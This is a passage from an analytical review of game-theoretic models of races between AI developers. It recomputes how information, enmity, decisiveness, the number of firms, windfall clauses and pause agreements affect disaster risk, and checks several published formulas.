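With public information, everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader's choice of safety depends on the gap Δ between its capability and the runner-up's. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing less than *s* − Δ, which would give the runner-up a payoff of less than *s* − Δ. Conceding would give it (1 − *e*)*s*, which is at least as good as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With a gap of 0.2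 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4.

When enmity is below 1, this isn't the only equilibrium. With the same gap of 0.2, suppose that the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, the runner-up chooses 0.1, and the leader wins ties. The leader would lose if it took any more care. The runner-up gets 0.15 by conceding and would get less than 0.1 by winning. Neither gains by changing, so this is an equilibrium, as is any tie in which the leader's safety is anywhere from Δ to Δ/*e*. Armstrong and colleagues use the safest of these equilibria without discussing the others. That choice seems right, because in all the others the runner-up has picked a level of safety that it would regret if it won. The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues also supports it. They add luck to the race and find a single equilibrium, in which the leader's safety approaches Δ/*e* as the effect of luck shrinks to zero.

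The disaster risk is the average of 1 − *s* over all the capabilities the winner might have or, with public information, over all possible gaps.

| Information | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Disaster risk at low *μ* | Disaster risk at high *μ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *μ*/(*en*) | 1 − *μ*/(*en*), if *μ* < *en* | 0 |
| Private | *x*/*k* | 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)*k*), if *μ* < *k* | *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) |
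| Public | Δ/*e* | 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)), if *μ* < *e* | 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) |

### Does more knowledge mean more danger?

The abstract's claim that each gain in knowledge adds to the danger holds in some races. One example is a race between two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 1.5. With no information, each team chooses a safety of 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the risk is 0.25. With private information, *k* is 2 and the risk is 1 − (2 × 1.5)/(3 × 2) = 0.50. With public information, the risk is 1 − 1.5/3 + 0.5³/(3 × 1.5²) = 0.52, only 2 percentage points higher than with private information.

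When enmity and *μ* are both 0.5, private information becomes the most dangerous scenario, with a risk of 0.78 against 0.67 for public information. When *μ* rises to 4 and enmity stays at 0.5, public information is again the most dangerous.

| Two teams | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
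| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

At an enmity of 0.5, the two lines cross where *μ* is 5/3. The formulas for low *μ* show that public information is safer than private whenever *μ* is smaller than *e*, for any number of teams and any enmity below 1. An enmity of exactly 1 is the only case in which public information is never safer, and even then the two tie as long as *μ* is no more than 1.

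Enmity matters so much when teams can see each other's capabilities. A runner-up that knows it is behind and doesn't greatly mind losing will concede, which lets the leader take more care. When capabilities are public, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety, up to the maximum of 1. Under private information, no team knows when to concede, and in a two-team race the same change raises safety by only a third, from *x*/2 to *x*/1.5.

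Armstrong and colleagues explain another effect that dominates at high *μ*. Under private information, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the teams are weak. The chance that all are weak shrinks in proportion to 1/*μ*ⁿ. Under public information, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, and the chance of a close race shrinks only in proportion to 1/*μ*. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 10, the risk is 0.8 percent under private information and 4.9 percent under public information.

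The reversal at low *μ* depends on which equilibrium the teams reach. If the leader's safety were Δ, the least safe possibility, the risk with public information in the second row of the table would be 0.83. This is higher than the 0.78 for private information, so the abstract's order would hold. Defending the abstract's order this way requires explaining why a runner-up would choose a level of safety that it hopes never to use.

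One part of the claim holds at every *n*, *μ* and positive *e*: the safest scenario is the one in which teams don't know even their own capability. No policy could easily bring this about, though, because companies already know how good their own systems are.

Armstrong and colleagues note in the body of the paper that public information can be safer when *μ* and enmity are low, and they suggest encouraging teams to share what they know in those situations. The abstract and conclusion omit this condition. Roussel and colleagues also omit it when they cite the paper for the view that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely. Bova and colleagues write more carefully that more knowledge "can" raise the risk. Gan cites the paper only for the narrower point that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

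### Fewer teams, less enmity and joint restraint

With no information or public information, each extra team raises the risk, except where the no-information risk is zero and stays at zero. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 1.5, the risk is 0.25 with no information and 0.52 with public information. With five teams, these figures rise to 0.70 and 0.75.

Private information again allows an exception. At an enmity of 0.5, *k* is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five. If *μ* is 1, the risk is 1 − 2/(3 × 1.5) = 0.56 for two teams and 1 − 5/(6 × 3) = 0.72 for five. If *μ* is 4, the risk is 1.5²/(3 × 4²) = 0.047 for two teams and 3⁵/(6 × 4⁵) = 0.040 for five. Five teams are riskier than two below a *μ* of about 3.78 and safer above it. With more teams, each one takes more risk at a given capability, but the winner is less likely to be a weak team, and at high *μ* the second effect is stronger.

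This exception matters less in practice than the one about information. It appears only where the risk is already about 5 percent or lower. At a *μ* of 4, the extra teams lower the risk by less than 1 percentage point, whereas at a *μ* of 1 they raise it by 17 points. Armstrong and colleagues say dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams didn't remember each other's capabilities.

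Less enmity lowers the risk in all three scenarios whenever the risk is above zero. Bova and colleagues base a proposal for a windfall clause on this result. Under such a clause, developers promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. If two firms with an enmity of 1 both pledge half the prize, and each values the donated half as much as it would value winning that half itself, the clause halves their enmity. With public information and a *μ* of 1.5, the risk then falls from 0.52 to 0.30. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they inherit the assumptions of the 2013 model. They suggest that its simplicity makes similar models likely to give the same main conclusions, but this conjecture still needs to be tested.

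The formulas also support joint restraint. In all three scenarios the most capable team wins, just as it would if every team chose complete safety, so a binding agreement that forced all teams to choose complete safety would leave no team worse off. With two teams, no information, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 1.5, it would raise each team's expected payoff from 0.375 to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. But the model includes no way to detect or punish a team that breaks the agreement, and because it doesn't represent time, a six-month pause and a ten-year pause are the same in it.

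### Sorting the assumptions

The 2013 model makes six main assumptions besides the substantial assumption that precautions slow a team down. The table sorts these six into the kinds that Kuorikoski and colleagues distinguish.

| Assumption | Kind | Role in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's safety counts | Substantial | Places the danger in the first finished AI, and none in accidents along the way |
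| The highest score always wins | Galilean and tractability | Shuts out luck, and permits exact formulas |
| A rival's safe win is never worse than a disaster | Galilean | Shuts out extreme hostility |
| Teams choose once, at the same moment | Galilean and tractability | Shuts out watching and responding, and avoids a model with many rounds |
| All capabilities up to *μ* are equally likely | Tractability | Keeps the averages easy to calculate |
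| Every team has the same enmity towards every other | Tractability | Lets one rule describe all teams |

Some of these labels can be disputed. If the main danger is an accident while a developer is still testing its system, losers can cause disasters too, and the assumption that only the winner's safety counts becomes Galilean because it omits a real influence. Limiting enmity to 1 rules out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues recognise that such teams are possible but place them outside the paper's scope.

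The model's single simultaneous choice of safety levels doesn't fit well with the paper's account of how teams reach the equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that each team might reduce its safety a little, then a little more, as the others do the same. This would require teams to see each other's precautions and revise their own, which they can't do in the formal model. Teams that could respond to cuts in safety might also respond to restraint, and a developer that met a serious danger late in the race might add precautions it had not planned.

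Armstrong and colleagues list several refinements that they left out of the model. Teams could have vague information about capabilities, or different levels of enmity towards different rivals. Safety levels and the final outcome could be uncertain. Teams could also reach equilibrium through a dynamic process instead of jumping straight to it. In the more cautious abstract of the 2016 version, Armstrong and colleagues say that their results point to ways of making AI development safer "should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis".

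### A convenience that changes a result

The finding that extra teams add danger depends on capabilities being evenly spread, an assumption that isn't on the paper's list. Because capability has a hard ceiling, adding teams crowds the best ones together just below it. The average gap between the leader and the runner-up is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so it falls from a third of *μ* with two teams to a sixth with five.

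Capability could instead follow an exponential distribution, which has no ceiling and in which high values become steadily rarer. By a standard property of this distribution, the gap between the best and second-best teams has the same distribution as a single team's capability, however many teams there are. With public information, the leader's safety depends only on that gap, so the number of teams no longer affects the risk.

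The same happens with no information. The chance that a cut of ε changes the winner is now ε/(*nm*) instead of ε/*μ*. The gain from cutting safety is ε*es*/(*nm*) and the loss is still ε/*n*, so *n* cancels out and every team chooses a safety of *m*/*e*, capped at 1. With an average capability of 0.75 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 0.25 with either two teams or five. When capabilities are spread evenly around the same average, the risk rises from 0.25 with two teams to 0.70 with five.

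The even spread is a tractability assumption, so this is the kind of failure that worries Kuorikoski and colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues give no reason to think that real capabilities are spread evenly. An adviser would need to find out whether a merger would widen the leader's expected advantage over the runner-up, because in this model it makes the race safer only if it does. Removing some of the developers near the frontier probably would widen that advantage if they are bunched together, but if one or two are far ahead, a merger among the stragglers might have no effect.

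### What is proved, and what to test first

The 2013 results are deductively valid, although the public-information formula requires a choice between equilibria. They prove that competition can make every team cut its precautions even though the cuts don't affect who wins. They also prove that the ranking of private and public information depends on *μ* at every level of enmity below 1. The proofs don't imply a general rule that developers should hide their capabilities or that they should reveal them.

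The assumption that the highest score always wins is the first one to test for advice on secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues call it a "strong assumption", and it has an extreme effect when information is public. A team with a tiny lead is certain to win but has to give up almost all safety, because the runner-up could otherwise overtake it with an equally small cut in safety. If luck played a part, a small cut would only slightly improve a team's chance of winning, so both teams would have less reason to make it.

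The assumption about how capabilities are spread among developers matters most for advice on mergers. For advice on slowing down, the most important assumption is that each developer chooses only once, because a real agreement has to hold while developers can watch each other and change their minds. The assumption of equal enmity seems less urgent, at least in a race between two similar rivals. The assumption that only the winner's safety counts becomes more important if developers run dangerous tests before anyone has won, since a merger or a pause would then also change how many of those tests take place.

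## One-shot models with one assumption changed

Later modellers dropped several of the 2013 model's assumptions, including that the highest score always wins. They kept the single simultaneous choice, so their results are easy to compare with the 2013 formulas.

### Adding luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues, writing in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2023, kept most of the 2013 model and applied it to two states. A state's performance *k* is still its capability *x* minus its safety *s*, but better performance now only improves its odds. State 1 beats state 2 with probability

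exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where exp is the exponential function. Economists call such a rule a contest success function. The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how surely a small lead in performance turns into winning. The formula can be rewritten as 1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))), so only the gap in performance matters. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when *m* is 5, 73 percent when it is 10 and 99 percent when it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, which is the 2013 rule.

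When two states are equally capable and know it, a state that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by *m*ε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, where *e* is enmity and *s* is the states' safety level, so the expected gain is *m*ε*es*/4. But the state already had an even chance of winning, and that victory is now less safe by ε, so the expected loss is ε/2. Gain and loss are equal when *s* = 2/(*me*). At an enmity of 0.9, both states choose complete safety if *m* is 2, a safety of 0.37 if *m* is 6, and 0.11 if *m* is 20. The extreme danger of a close race in the 2013 model therefore comes from its assumption that the winner is certain.

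Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify. They expect it to be low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one.

More decisive races are also more dangerous in models with quite different contest functions. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, uses the ratio of the developers' strengths instead of the gap between them, and finds that if the strongest developer is likely enough to win, all of them drop all restraint, however small the prize. In Gan's model, a developer's chance of winning depends on how early it arrives. Halving the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, and doubling the sensitivity raises the probability to 81 percent. Simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues show one small exception, in which the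 risk falls slightly once *m* passes about 20 when capabilities are public.

### What states learn about each other

Here, as in the 2013 model, states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically to get ahead when they learn that they are close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is safer than private information except when decisiveness is high. They illustrate this with an enmity of 0.9 and a *μ* of 1.44, where the ranking changes at an *m* of about 6. These values make a good test because the 2013 formulas give a risk of 0.49 under both private and public information, so any difference at lower values of *m* must come from luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that in a close race with public information, cutting safety gains a state much less once luck affects the outcome, so both states quickly become more careful.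 Under private information, they argue, the typical gap between winner and loser is larger, and safety responds more slowly.

The formula for private information in their August 2023 manuscript fails a simple check, however. If *μ* is close to zero, all states are equally capable and have nothing to learn about each other, so safety should be 2/(*me*) whatever they know. Their formula for no information gives this answer, but at an enmity of 1, their formula for private information gives 1.39/*m* instead of 2/*m*, which makes the race look more dangerous than it is. The formula seems to apply luck to the states' capabilities, whereas the contest function applies it to their performance, after safety has reduced it.

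The private-information case can also be solved numerically, directly from the contest function, by finding for each capability the safety level at which a small cut in safety no longer raises the expected payoff. The table compares approximate disaster risks at an enmity of 0.9 and a *μ* of 1.44.

| Decisiveness | Public | Private, manuscript's formula | Private, solved directly |
|---|---|---|---|
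| 4 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| No luck | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The manuscript's formula reproduces the change in ranking near *m* = 6. In the direct solution, private information is safer at both *m* = 4 and *m* = 6, so in this case luck makes secrecy the safer option, the opposite of the published conclusion. Other values of enmity and *μ* may give other rankings. The two opposing effects are real, but the claim that openness is safer while research is uncertain needs a new derivation before anyone bases advice on it.

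### When the loser can also cause a disaster

The 2013 model counts only the winner's safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead weight the winner's safety by *γ*, which is between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's by 1 − *γ*. They have in mind races that involve a series of risky tests. For example, a United States satellite launch failed in December 1957, two months before the country's first success.

With no information about capabilities, this change multiplies each state's safety by 1 − *e*(1 − *γ*), unless the state would already have chosen more safety than the maximum allows. If enmity is 0.9 and both states' precautions count equally, the factor is 0.55. With *m* at 6 and *μ* at 1.44, the risk rises from 0.05 to 0.48. States choose less safety because precautions have become a public good, and part of each state's effort now protects its rival's victory, which it values less than its own.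 In simulations with public information and *m* at 5 and 10, the risk also rises steadily as the loser's safety is given more weight.

If AI systems can cause disasters during testing, competition does more harm than the 2013 model implies, and an agreement that binds every developer would do more good.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how bad they consider a disaster. A state that greatly fears disaster chooses less safety against a careless rival than against another careful state. One careless participant can therefore make the others less careful. This effect does not appear in the 2013 model, which assumes equal enmity.

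### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In the models so far, a team has a fixed capability and gives up some of it to be safe. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm instead divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spending on safety lowers the probability that AGI brings doom, but delays AGI's arrival.

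They find that splitting the industry among more firms raises both total speed and the risk of doom once AGI arrives. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms enter. This comparison holds the industry's total resources fixed, so devoting more to speed leaves less for safety.

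A much simpler race with invented numbers shows the effect of the fixed pool. Suppose *N* firms divide a pool of resources equally, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed. A safe win is worth 1, and every other outcome is worth 0. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the fraction of the whole pool that the winner spent on safety. In equilibrium, each firm spends (*N* − 1)/(2*N* − 1) of its resources on speed, which is 33 percent with two firms and 44 percent with five.

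With two firms, the winner spends a third of the pool on safety, so the risk is 0.67. With five, it spends a ninth, and the risk is 0.89. If the three extra firms had instead brought their own resources, making each of the five as rich as each of the original two, the risk would be 0.72. In this example, competition for the lead accounts for about a quarter of the increase. The rest arises because the same resources are divided among more firms, so each has less to spend on safety.

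Whether the fixed pool is realistic depends on the policy. It is realistic for a merger, which combines two firms' chips and researchers, and for a period when the supply of chips can't grow, but not for the entry of a firm that brings new investors and data centres.

### The critical market size

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Below that size, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI.

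For example, suppose that a safe win is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, and that doom is worth −300 to every firm. If the probability of doom is 20 percent, building AGI is worth 80 − 60 = 20 to the winner. If extra competitors push that probability to 30 percent, it is worth 70 − 90 = −20, and all the firms would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that drops out while its rivals continue still has an expected loss of 90, so it would rather win and lose only 20. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris, a firm that will suffer a catastrophe whether or not it takes part "may as well participate". The critical market size in this example is the number of firms at which the probability of doom reaches 25 percent.

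The effect of resources on safety changes sign at the same critical size. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer below that size and more dangerous above it. Timing probably explains this. A firm that expects to gain from AGI is impatient for it, so it is tempted to spend on speed. If all firms are richer, AGI will come soon anyway, so the firm can spend more on safety. A firm that expects to lose from AGI wants it to come later, so it holds back its spending on speed. But when its rivals are richer, its restraint delays AGI by very little, so it has less reason to hold back.

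A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded industry but increase it in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both speed and safety. It is hard to know whether an industry is above or below the critical size. A firm's decision to race doesn't reveal this, because firms race in both cases.

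### Extra developers without a fixed pool

Gan tests the fixed-pool assumption by letting each developer keep its own computing power when others enter. He calculates a hurdle, which is how much one more month of delay must reduce the whole industry's cumulative hazard before a developer accepts it. Cumulative hazard is his running total of danger over the takeoff period. The hurdle is 5.0 percent a month with two developers, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. The share of computing power used for research rises with the hurdle, from 11 percent to 50 percent and then to the maximum of 95 percent. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 percent to 75 percent and then 81 percent.

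These figures assume that extra developers don't by themselves add danger. Gan also considers the case where each developer adds its own danger. His formula then gives hurdles of 7.5, 8.3, 8.0 and 7.5 percent for two, three, four and five developers, so each one races hardest when there are three. With four or five, each races a little less hard, but more of them are doing dangerous work, and the total risk still rises in every case he calculates, up to five developers. He doesn't prove that it always rises.

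Polborn, who also co-wrote the fixed-pool model, had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In his 2025 model, each developer chooses how few restrictions to place on its technology, and a catastrophe occurs if the most reckless developer passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance. A developer that is more careful than the most reckless one lowers its own chance of winning without making anybody safer, so in equilibrium all developers choose the same level of recklessness. There are many such equilibria, including one with no restraint, and Polborn concentrates on the safest.

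In that equilibrium, two competitors are worse than three or more, provided that no developer values victory more than it fears catastrophe. With *N* equal competitors, a developer that becomes 1 percent more reckless raises its chance of winning by *α*(*N* − 1)/*N*² percentage points, where *α* measures how much the contest favours the strongest developer. The fraction is 0.25 for two developers, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. Adding competitors therefore reduces the advantage of recklessness but hardly changes the harm a developer suffers in a catastrophe.

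Polborn gives an example in which *α* is 30 and the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. His formula gives a risk of 0.42 with two developers and 0.21 with ten. But the formula only ensures that no developer gains from a slight increase in recklessness. With ten developers at 0.21, one of them could gain by becoming about 10 percent more reckless, which would raise its chance of winning from 10 to 69 percent. The lowest risk at which no developer gains from any increase in recklessness, large or small, is about 0.34. Two developers are still the worst case in this example, but going from two to ten reduces the risk much less than the formula suggests.

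The disagreement depends largely on how dangers combine. If developers can make separate mistakes, each extra developer adds to the danger, as in Gan's second calculation. If all developers approach the same unknown threshold with similar systems, the danger depends only on the most reckless one. Polborn's historical example, the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, fits the second case. Losing control of an AI system seems closer to the first, since it could result from a fault in one company's training or security that its rivals had avoided. That favours the advice to have fewer developers, although none of these models can show how much safer a particular merger would be.

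### Making defeat less costly

The windfall clause proposed for AI developers changes only the payoffs in the 2013 model. Bova and colleagues show that if firms pledge a share *τ* of the prize, enmity falls from *e* to *e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*), where *d* measures how far the firms' values differ from those of the causes that receive the money, on the same scale as enmity. In the earlier example, where pledging half the prize halved enmity and cut the risk from 0.52 to 0.30, *d* was 0. If *d* is 0.5, the same pledge lowers enmity by only a third, and the risk falls only to 0.38.

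The clause acts only through enmity, so it still improves safety when luck is added to the model. Two equal firms that know each other's capabilities choose a safety of 2/(*me*), so lowering enmity by a third raises safety by half, up to the maximum. The assumption that a firm would pay after winning an extremely valuable technology is harder to defend. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that such a firm might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

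### A choice between racing and pausing

Roussel and colleagues made two changes at once in their model of two states racing towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. They allowed the harm from a disaster to exceed the benefit of a safe victory, and they limited each state to racing or pausing. Pausing is completely safe, while racing has a fixed safety level of 0.85, so a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster.

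If the states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/*σ*)), where Δ is its lead in capability. This is the contest function of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with *m* equal to 1/*σ*. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formula one state always wins, and *σ* only determines how much luck affects which one. Even when both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely. A pause in this model is therefore a delay until the technology is safe, and the results don't cover a permanent ban.

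Suppose that the states are equally capable, *σ* is 0.1, and a safe defeat is worth nothing. *C* is the harm from a disaster, measured in units of the benefit of a safe victory. If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, so the expected value for each is 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time, but its victory is worth only 0.85 − 0.15*C* on average. The expected value of racing, 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), falls to 0.5 when *C* is 1.59. At that value or higher, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause.

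If the rival is racing, the cost of a disaster must be much higher for pausing to be worthwhile. The pausing state wins only 18 percent of the time and still suffers if the rival causes a disaster. Its expected payoff is 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15*C*, compared with 0.425 − 0.15*C* if it also races. Pausing becomes the better choice when *C* exceeds 8.86.

These thresholds and two similar ones for unequal states divide the possible situations into four regions. The last row of the table uses a lead of 0.22, which gives the leader a 90 percent chance when both states make the same choice.

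| Region | Equilibrium | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal states, *C* below 1.59 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Equal states, *C* from 1.59 to 8.86 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal states, *C* above 8.86 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Lead of 0.22, *C* from 0.97 to 3.66 |

In the Trust region, both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each will pause only if it expects the other to. Subversion occurs because a strong leader will probably win even if it is careful, while the laggard's best chance of winning is to be less careful.

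More luck makes pausing easier. When *σ* is 0.2, the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.76 and 2.16. This result is consistent with the finding that decisive races are more dangerous.

### Which of the two changes matters

A costlier disaster only lowers enmity, which the 2013 model already allows, so the new regions must come from restricting each state to two choices. If equal states can instead choose any level of safety, with *σ* still at 0.1 and the same payoffs, decisiveness is 10 and enmity is 1/(1 + *C*). Each state then chooses a safety of (1 + *C*)/5, up to the maximum of 1, so both choose complete safety once *C* reaches 4. Each value of *C* gives only one equilibrium, so the Trust region disappears.

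The table shows what happens as the safety of a racing state changes.

| Safety when racing | Both pausing is stable from | Both racing is stable up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | *C* = 0 | *C* = 72.7 |
| 0.85 | *C* = 1.59 | *C* = 8.86 |
| 0.95 | *C* = 2.93 | *C* = 5.16 |
| Any level | Complete safety from *C* = 4 | Some risk up to *C* = 4 |

Fixing the safety of a racing state makes a mutual pause look more stable, because the only way to cheat is to take a large risk. When *C* is 2, a state that breaks a mutual pause loses if it drops its safety to 0.85 but gains if it drops it only to 0.95. Fixing safety also makes a mutual race look more stable, because a racing state that wants to be a little more careful has to stop racing.

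Limiting states to two choices also affects the size of the danger. At a *C* of 2, the two-choice model has a disaster risk of either zero or 15 percent. If states can choose any level of safety, they settle on 0.6, and the risk is 40 percent. The 15 percent figure comes from surveys of AI researchers' expectations, so the two-choice model treats as fixed a risk that competition would help determine.

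Roussel and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that governments do make coarse decisions, and they propose adding a third option, more safety without a halt, in later work. Governments may well face a yes-or-no decision on whether to sign a moratorium, but after signing, a state or one of its companies could secretly continue some forbidden research or shorten some of its tests. The lower threshold of 1.59 applies only if inspectors can prevent such small violations. If they can't, the better guide is 4, the threshold for states that can choose any level of safety.

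## Models in which developers watch each other and respond

In a one-shot race, a developer that takes more care can't lead its rival to do the same, because both have already chosen. When developers make a series of choices, one developer's restraint can lead others to hold back too. In the two-developer race with a 60 percent chance of disaster, letting B see A's choice was enough to make both switch from speed to care. But a rival that sees restraint can also exploit it by pressing on alone. Which happens depends on how quickly developers notice each other's actions, whether they can change their minds, and what causes the danger.

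In the models below, information is mostly about what a rival is doing now, whereas in the one-shot models it was about how capable the rivals were before anyone moved.

### Stopping for good

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop their technology at the same constant speed, and each decides only when to stop. A firm that stops can never resume, but it keeps earning profits from the technology it has. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster strikes, depends on the more advanced firm's technology and falls to zero once both firms have stopped. A disaster ends all profits. In the basic version, each firm sees at once when the other stops.

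Fudenberg and Koh prove upper and lower limits on how far the more advanced firm goes in any equilibrium. Both limits depend on how the growth rate of a firm's profits compares with the hazard rate, because developing for a moment longer raises the firm's future profits by some percentage but exposes all of them to the hazard. A firm whose rival has stopped should therefore continue as long as its profit growth rate exceeds the hazard rate.

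For example, suppose two firms divide a market of fixed size, and firm 1's share is exp(*kx*₁)/(exp(*kx*₁) + exp(*kx*₂)), where *x* is each firm's technology in years of development and *k* is 0.2. This is the contest function of Emery-Xu and colleagues, applied to market shares instead of chances of winning. The hazard after *t* years is 0.01*t*, or 10 percent a year in year 10. If only one firm develops, its profits grow at a rate of 0.2 times its rival's share.

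When the firms are level, each has half the market, so this growth rate is 10 percent a year. The hazard reaches 10 percent in year 10, which is the ceiling. If one firm stops then, the other sees it and has no reason to continue, because the hazard now outweighs the growth it could get even against a rival that has stopped. Each firm therefore knows it can end the race by stopping, and neither goes further.

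The floor comes from the firm with the least to gain from continuing, which is one whose rival never started, because it already has most of the market. Its profits grow at 0.2/(exp(0.2*t*) + 1), which falls to the level of the hazard after about 5.2 years, when both are 5.2 percent. Any other firm left alone in the race would go at least that far. The two firms also can't stop together any earlier, because each would gain by letting the other stop and then continuing alone.

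Perfect visibility limits this race, but the chance of a disaster is still 13 percent if development ends at the floor and 39 percent if it ends at the ceiling. Because the market has a fixed size, the firms gain nothing when both develop, and with a binding agreement they would both stop on the first day.

The ceiling changes a lot when the numbers change. Its proof also works for more than two firms, and with *n* level firms the growth rate is 0.2 × (1 − 1/*n*).

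| Race | Ceiling in years | Disaster risk at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 39% |
| Market share twice as sensitive to technology (*k* = 0.4) | 20 | 86% |
| Half the hazard (0.005*t*) | 20 | 63% |
| Three firms | 13.3 | 59% |
| Five firms | 16 | 72% |

The last two rows support having fewer developers, although a ceiling is a worst case, not a forecast. Halving the hazard makes the worst case worse, because firms go twice as far before the danger makes them stop.

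Fudenberg and Koh also changed the structure of the risk. If each active firm adds to the hazard, the ceiling they can prove depends on the hazard from a single active firm, so the extra danger from a second firm doesn't lower it. If the hazard persists after everyone has stopped, the ceiling depends on how fast the hazard is growing. A firm then compares its profit growth with the growth of the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. Suppose the discount rate is 5 percent and the hazard rises by 1 percentage point a year. Continuing costs the firm 10 percent of its future profits a year when the hazard is 5 percent, but only 5 percent when the hazard is 15 percent, because the higher hazard has already reduced the profits it can expect. So the result that a higher hazard shortens the race depends on the assumption that stopping removes the hazard.

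### Noticing too late

Next, suppose there is a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground to its rival, and the hazard continues. If the delay is long enough, stopping first is no longer worthwhile, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until a disaster occurs.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a race in which firms that could see each other perfectly would stop at once. A firm's profits grow by 50 percent a year with its own progress and shrink by 25 percent a year with its rival's. The hazard is constant at 1, so a disaster arrives after a year on average, and the discount rate is 10 percent. For each unit of current profit, a simultaneous stop is worth 10 and an endless race 1.18. Stopping first is also worth 1.18 if the rival takes 15 years on average to respond by stopping, so endless racing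 is an equilibrium only if the average delay is at least that long. The delay must be this long because an endless race is worth so little compared with a simultaneous stop.

With a shorter delay, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, though possibly too late. Each prefers the other to stop first, because the firm that stops second gains ground during the delay. The race becomes a war of attrition, in which both firms hold out as the danger grows. Fudenberg and Koh show that if detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot of the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the average delay. In the illustration, holding out for even one year would bring a 63 percent chance of disaster.

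### Doubting that a rival will ever stop

So far each firm has been certain that its rival responds to incentives. Fudenberg and Koh now allow for a type of firm that never stops. Trust is the probability that a rival is not of this type. The rest of the set-up is the same as in the illustration above, with a constant hazard high enough that a rational firm stops as soon as it sees its rival stop.

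Rational firms can stop in two ways. They can stop together on an agreed date without waiting for proof, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster detection makes it safer to go first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also makes an agreed date less reliable, because a firm tempted to keep developing until it has proof that its rival stopped will get that proof sooner, and so loses less by waiting.

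These effects divide trust into three zones, provided that stopping on an agreed date requires less trust than stopping first. When trust is low, no rational firm ever stops, and disaster is certain. When trust is intermediate, stopping on an agreed date and racing forever are both equilibria. When trust is high, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival is likely enough to keep racing, which limits the probability that two rational firms race forever.

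Faster detection raises the trust firms need to stop on an agreed date and lowers the trust they need to stop first, so a race can pass through all three zones as detection improves. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustration, at a trust level of about 8 percent, rational firms can stop together if the average detection delay is more than 2.3 years. Between 2.3 and 0.56 years, they never stop. Below 0.56 years, stopping first becomes worthwhile, so firms do stop.

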